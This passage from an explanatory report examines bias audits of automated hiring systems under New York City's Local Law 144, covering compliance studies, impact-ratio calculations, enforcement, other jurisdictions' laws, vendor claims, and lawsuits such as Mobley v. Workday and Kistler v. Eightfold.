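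The audit does not cover age or disability, so a system that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios by sex and race. The auditor also doesn't have to check validity, so even random "culture fit" scores could do very well. The employer must disclose that it assesses culture fit, but not whether the score measures culture fit or whether culture fit is relevant to the job.

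Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also does not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision process around it. If a recruiter reviews the software's recommendations, the two approaches could give different ratios.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits. They acted as determined job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

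The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a hiring system, or may use one that the law does not cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Some may not have known about the law, or may have chosen to withhold a bad result. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from outside. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but do not know how many should.

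The main cause is the definition of a covered system, which depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, and each employer decides that for itself. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such systems for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour without producing an audit, though nobody can tell whether the people who replaced the software treated applicants more fairly.

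Employers also have a reason to hide poor results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for one system at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a low published ratio would help the people suing. Several audit firms interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

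### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits and found 44 reports published by early November 2024. Because some reports covered several systems or jobs, they contained 116 separate audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, or 2.3%. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A complete audit has 23 ratios, so if each independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would include at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample. All the low ratios they found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

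Data quality varied widely. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make the source clear. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit tested the arithmetic but provided no information about the hiring system. Another auditor used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that the audits JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue's products included figures from the same underlying analysis. The rules on pooled data may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell from such an audit how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

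Many reports also lacked basic information. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of audits, and in 86% they could not find the legally required date of the employer's first use of the system. More than half of the audits gave at least one ratio above 1. That should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group rate, but auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may not have needed a new audit because they had stopped using the system.

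### How much the missing applicants could matter

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between:

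s / (n + x)  and  (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the system rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if the system selected them all instead. Dividing each limit by the highest group selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a system selected 450 of 1,000 applicants known to be Black, and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%. The published ratio is 0.90. If the race of another 200 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be as low as 0.75 (if all 200 are Black and none were selected, which makes the selection rate 450 / 1,200, or 37.5%) or as high as 1.08 (if all 200 are Black and all were selected).

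In audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by checking how many applicants of unknown race the system selected, which they should already be able to find out. If it selected 90 of the 200 in the example, then at worst the 110 it rejected were all Black. The lowest possible selection rate becomes 450 / 1,110, or 40.5%, and the lowest ratio 0.81. That is above 0.8, so auditors could rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, at least if the best group's rate stayed the same. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws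 require auditors to report results for applicants of unknown race or sex.

### How the city checked compliance

The department has relied mostly on complaints, and few have arrived. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and had produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

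The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. One company may account for several of these, and nobody has established that all of them were breaches. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out any that had hidden an audit or never commissioned one.

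Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later found that the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

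Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026 after Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed him. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that the department's enforcement has become much more aggressive, but the cases it lists concern delivery workers' pay, hidden fees and employment agencies, and none involves Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such systems affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the duties of private employers.

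### Duties in other places

Other governments have mostly chosen different methods. None of the three listed below New York City in the table requires employers to publish impact ratios.

| Place | Testing for bias | Disclosure or records | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent audit every year | Published ratios and a notice to applicants | In force since July 2023 |
| California | Not compulsory, but relevant evidence in a discrimination case | Employer keeps records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
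| Illinois | No audit required | Notice that the employer uses AI | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union | Vendor examines its data for possible bias | Employer informs applicants | Due in December 2027 |

California's regulations on automated decisions give employers a reason to test their hiring systems but don't require it. In a discrimination case, either side can point to the quality, date and results of an employer's tests, or to the fact that it did none. The regulations are part of the state's general law on employment discrimination, so they also cover age and disability.

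Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI to make them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, so an employer that never tests its system may break the law without knowing it. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

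The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating how vendors build a system. Vendors will have to look for biases in their training and test data that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They will also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which New York City's law does not require. But vendors of recruitment software will normally assess their own compliance, so the check is less independent than the one required by the city's law.

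Colorado and Connecticut also passed laws on automated decisions in 2026. Colorado's law replaced a 2024 statute whose effective date the state had already postponed from February to June 2026.

### What vendors claim

Before any of these laws took effect, employers had to judge hiring systems largely by what vendors chose to publish. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues recorded what 18 vendors claimed on their websites. They read every page, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars, but did not ask for demonstrations or test any products.

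| What the website contained | Vendors, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Some mention of bias | 15 |
| A discussion of legal compliance or adverse impact for the vendor's own product | 7 |
| The four-fifths rule by name | 3 |
| Any information about validation | 5 |

Even the last figure is generous because it includes two vendors that said they had validated their tests but gave no details. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions but nothing comparable on the algorithm that turned the answers into recommendations.

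All the vendors that made specific claims about fairness defined it as similar selection rates across groups. Raghavan and colleagues suggest this is because the Uniform Guidelines call for validation only where there is adverse impact. A vendor that keeps the ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8 can therefore spare its clients the expense of validation. Clients might still want evidence that the product works, but the vendor can decide on commercial grounds whether to supply it.

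Some claims were hard to test. Knockri, which analysed video interviews, called its software unbiased because its database contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate. But any system that scores people gives some answers higher scores than others, so it has at least an implicit standard.

No one appears to have repeated the review of vendors' websites, but Gerchick and colleagues found that vendors had begun to cite bias audits. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public summary did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which relied entirely on test data, came with a dashboard that marked every result green. One auditor declared that systems had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a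 system.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a vendor's claim to have passed an audit under it may mean that the impact ratios were above 0.8, that the system met the auditor's own standard, or only that someone did the calculation. An employer considering the product would learn more by asking for the number of applicants of unknown race or sex, the ratios at the cut-off it plans to use, and the results for its own kind of job. It would also have to ask for a validity study, which the audit does not require.

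## Documented failures and court cases

An insider, a journalist or a rejected applicant may expose a fault in a hiring system even when the employer or vendor publishes nothing. The best-known cases range from press reports to lawsuits, but no court in any of them has weighed the evidence and found that the system discriminated.

| Case | Claimed fault | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
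| Amazon's résumé tool | Marked down women | Press report; Amazon abandoned the tool |
| iTutorGroup | Rejected older applicants automatically | Settled in 2023, with no finding |
| HireVue's facial analysis | Scored people on unproven signals | Complaint to a regulator; HireVue dropped the feature |
| Intuit and HireVue | Refused captions to a deaf applicant | Complaint to civil-rights agencies, with no public finding |
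| Workday | Disadvantaged older, Black, female and disabled applicants | Lawsuit in progress |
| Eightfold | Compiled reports that applicants could not see or correct | Lawsuit filed in January 2026 |

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon began building a program in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, according to an October 2018 Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. The model had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* reports that it also marked down résumés that mentioned all-women colleges.

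A model could learn to penalize the word "women's" from past hiring decisions. Suppose that 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied, the company hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, and a tenth of the women had the word on their résumés. It would then appear on 1.1% of the successful résumés and 2.1% of the unsuccessful ones, so the model would treat it as a sign of a weak applicant. If the company had hired 10% of both sexes, the word would appear on 2% of the résumés in both groups and the model would ignore it. A shortage of women among past applicants is therefore not enough to make a model that predicts hiring decisions penalize the word. It could be enough in a model that rewards resemblance to the typical past applicant, and the press accounts do not make clear which kind Amazon built.

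Amazon's engineers made the program ignore the terms they had found, but they could not be sure it would not pick up others. The program also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. It often recommended unqualified people as well, a problem that gets less attention. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can learn a preference for men from past records. It does not show that Amazon rejected any particular woman because of the tool, and no outsider has published an impact ratio for the tool.

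### iTutorGroup's age limit

iTutorGroup hired people to teach English online to students in China. In a lawsuit filed in 2022, the EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had entered her real date of birth and received an immediate rejection. The next day she sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

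She had in effect run a paired test on herself. One pair usually proves little, but a fixed age limit would produce the instant rejection and subsequent interview that she received. The EEOC said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States.

In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, adopt new anti-discrimination policies and invite the rejected applicants to apply again. It denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the facts. The EEOC described a rule that someone had written into the software, with no trained model involved, although many reports called this the agency's first settlement over AI in hiring. Changing the birth date on an application, as the applicant did, would probably not have exposed a model that only lowered older people's scores slightly, because the result might have stayed the same.

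### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue used to score some applicants partly on their facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that these assessments were unproven and could be biased, and that HireVue misled applicants about how they worked. The commission does not appear to have ruled on the complaint. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis, saying it added little to the analysis of applicants' words.

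That explanation concerns validity. If facial movements added little to the predictions, the feature exposed applicants to a risk of bias for almost no benefit. But HireVue's decision to drop the feature does not prove that the feature discriminated against anyone, and the company still scored what applicants said.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other lawyers filed a complaint with state and federal civil-rights agencies against HireVue and Intuit, which makes accounting software. Their client, a deaf Indigenous woman, had worked for Intuit and applied for a promotion that required a HireVue video interview. According to the complaint, she asked for captions written by a person and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise active listening.

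The complaint also alleged that speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak English with a Native American accent. Intuit and HireVue denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, the claim about biased scoring fails, but the claim about captions could still succeed, because the duty to accommodate disability applies whether a person or a program scores the answers. Neither agency appears to have published a finding.

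### Whether a vendor can be liable

Derek Mobley sued Workday, the company that made the hiring software, and none of the employers that rejected him. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting one. He applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

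He sued Workday in February 2023. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much of the new version to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the ruling contains no finding about how Workday's software behaves.

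Workday argued that the discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers let it decide which applicants to reject and which to advance to an interview, traditionally part of an employer's job. In Lin's view, it made no difference that the customers had delegated this job to software. She cited a 1982 case in which an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. She reasoned that the administrator should not escape liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

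Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who do not know this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would fail unless the employer knew. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, nobody would answer for the vendor's deliberate act. The gap is narrower for disparate impact, since a claim against the employer does not require intent. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, relaying Reuters, reports that Mobley's federal case now rests on disparate impact because Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate.

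Under the ruling, a vendor is not liable as an agent if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer sorts by age. On this theory, a vendor whose customer typed in an age limit like iTutorGroup's would probably not be liable, but one whose model generated its own recommendations might be.

The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage. It relied partly on guidance about AI and adverse impact that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. The 2024 ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. Applicants can still sue employers directly.

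### The age collective

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and the district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let them invite others to join. Age claims follow the procedure of American wage law, which requires each person to sign up to a joint case, called a collective. Preliminary certification only allows the court to notify people who might want to join. The test for granting it is barely stricter than the test for surviving a motion to dismiss, and the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective after both sides have exchanged evidence.

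The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software automatically rejected the applicant.

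Workday replied that nobody met the definition, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person made the final decision.

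Workday also objected that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, an injury that unqualified applicants can suffer too. Qualifications could still affect who receives damages. Workday warned that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, because its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through the platform during the period. Lin did not accept the size of the group as a reason to withhold notice.

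Workday also argued that the effect of its features would vary by employer. Lin replied that applicants can prove a common policy with statistics on its net effect, even if some employers show no gap. But pooling results can hide serious gaps, as it did for dozens of positions in the pymetrics records. If the same happened with Workday's features, the collective could lose on the pooled figures even though applicants to certain jobs had strong cases of their own.

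In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this in March 2026. Two federal appeals courts had already ruled against applicants on this point, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), though their decisions do not bind a court in California. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, found Workday's argument weak in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* because courts and the EEOC had accepted such claims for years, but the two appeals rulings make it stronger than she suggests. A nationwide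 age collective depends on the answer. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so it may come up again after a trial.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin mostly denied another motion by Workday to dismiss the case. Workday argued that applicants living outside California could not sue under that state's discrimination law. Lin disagreed because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not the employer is liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She struck out one applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory based on Workday's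 use of the tools to hire its own staff, because the applicants had added them without her permission.

The same ruling revived a disability claim that Lin had dismissed in March. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, now alleges that software can detect signs of illness such as medical leave or employment gaps. A model can put people with serious illnesses at a disadvantage even if, as Bussing suspected, it cannot tell that an applicant has cancer or asthma. If it marks down every employment gap, it penalizes a year of chemotherapy just as it does a year spent looking after a parent. Hughes has not yet had to prove that Workday's software does this.

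### Workday's defence

Workday denies all the claims. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer has asked for and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Tools built this way can still rely on proxies for those traits, so this answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact. Workday also said that its customers make the hiring decisions, which bears more directly on the claims that remain.

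The applicants asked in September 2026 to add class actions for race, sex, age and disability. A class, unlike a collective, can include people who have not signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments from the two filings.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. The case now concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built these features using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to examine the decisions job by job.

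It also says that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against treating a rejection as a sign of AI, but it is weak evidence on whether the features disadvantage anyone, because most applications fail anyway. Customers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. If a feature cut a person's chance of an offer from 8% to 5%, both groups of employers would still reject most of that person's applications.

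The same figures help in judging Mobley's record. If every application had a 7.6% chance of an offer, someone who sent 100 would have about one chance in 2,700 of getting none. If each had a 2% chance, the probability of getting none would be 13%. His rejections could therefore reflect discrimination, strong competition for the jobs he chose or employers' own filters. The speed of the Unum rejection suggests that a program was involved, but an ordinary rule about experience or location would have been just as fast.

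Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined would have to sue individually, which few could afford to do over one rejected job application. That ruling would leave open whether the software discriminates, because it would decide only whether their claims belong together.

### What discovery could reveal

A researcher who sends invented résumés to employers sees only which applicants get a reply, not their Candidate Skills Match ratings or whether the employer uses that feature. Fewer than one in five employers in Workday's comparison had enabled any of the disputed features, so a test of Workday's customers in general would mostly measure decisions made without those features.

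Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, could supply the missing information. Suppose an employer's records show that the software rated 40% of applicants under 40 as "good" or "strong", but only 30% of those over 40, an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose also that recruiters interviewed 20% of the people with those ratings and 4% of everyone else, regardless of age. Then 10.4% of the younger applicants and 8.8% of the older ones got interviews, a ratio of 0.85. The recruiters' choices narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. If they had ignored the ratings, there would have been no gap in interviews.

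Even these records would leave some doubt about cause, because recruiters might have preferred the same people without seeing a rating. Comparing the same employer's interviews before and after it switched the feature on would be more convincing, but only the employer and Workday have the dates needed to do this.

The applicants have obtained little of this so far. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on their main requests on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

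| What the applicants asked for | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias tests | Refused | Its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice |
| Records of its customers' applicants | Refused | Workday has no right to obtain them on demand |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Granted | They may show what it knew about disparities, since it uses the same tools |

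The first refusal allows a vendor to advertise its testing while keeping the results secret. Workday told HR Dive that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Beeler held that publicly mentioning the tests did not oblige the company to disclose them. In an earlier dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on group membership for the records used to evaluate its models for bias. The lawyers may have assembled other data for their tests, but outsiders cannot check what those tests measured. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that the results can stay secret. California's rules on automated decisions encourage disclosure, because an employer must show its tests to get credit for them in court.

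The second refusal depended on Workday's contract with its customers, which gives each customer ownership of its applicants' data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Beeler found that the contract's exception for court orders did not give Workday control of the data. The applicants must therefore seek the records from hundreds of employers, some of which have told them to ask Workday.

In January 2026, Judge Lin criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for sending no demands to any employer in the three months since they received Workday's list of customers (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). By November, the plaintiffs' statistical expert had declined to give an opinion on causation and had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used as a proxy for age.

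The applicants have to prove their case, so Workday is entitled to point to gaps in the evidence. But those gaps result from legal privilege, contracts and slow lawyers, and they don't show that the software treats older people equally.

### Eightfold and the right to see a file

A suit filed against Eightfold AI in January 2026 avoids most of these obstacles because the applicants do not have to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, job applicants allege that Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for employers, compiled reports on them in breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on the files that companies keep about consumers. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, the duties at stake include checking accuracy, disclosing the information and correcting disputed data.

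The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports used in hiring as well as credit scores. When an employer wants to choose staff using a report from a company that gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, it must first tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy. She can then dispute errors, and the company that wrote the report normally has 30 days to investigate.

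Such a right would help the analyst with the gap year if a parser had misread her dates and turned one year out of work into five. She would not need statistics on other applicants or have to rely on a protected characteristic. She might also learn from the file whether a model had scored her, which the people suing Workday are still trying to establish in their own cases.

The main legal question is whether Eightfold is a reporting company under the act. The company has said it uses data that candidates choose to share or that employers provide, and does not scrape social media. A vendor that only processes an employer's own files looks more like a software supplier than a credit bureau. The applicants can answer that the act also covers companies that evaluate information, and that a score is an evaluation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, took a similar view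 of hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in 2025. No court appears to have decided this question for this kind of software.

Even if the applicants win, the right to correct a file would cover only factual errors, such as a misread date. An applicant could not use it to challenge the weight that a model gives to a correct fact. If a model gave a woman a low score because she had spent a year out of work, she could see the score but would have no error to correct.

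### Which faults reach court

These cases are a poor guide to how often hiring systems discriminate, because each began with something that an outsider, or an employee willing to talk, could see. The iTutorGroup applicant got a different answer after changing only the birth date. Mobley received a rejection in the middle of the night, and the woman at Intuit knew she had asked for captions. Amazon's fault became public only because people who knew about the project spoke to a reporter.

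A fault that slightly lowers many people's chances is hard for any one applicant to notice. Suppose a model cuts the chance of an interview for applicants over 50 from 10% to 8%. Someone in that group who applies for 50 jobs can expect four interviews instead of five, and would put the difference down to luck. Across 100,000 applications from people over 50, the group would lose 2,000 interviews. By comparison, the age limit at iTutorGroup, which one person exposed in two days, turned away about 200 applicants.
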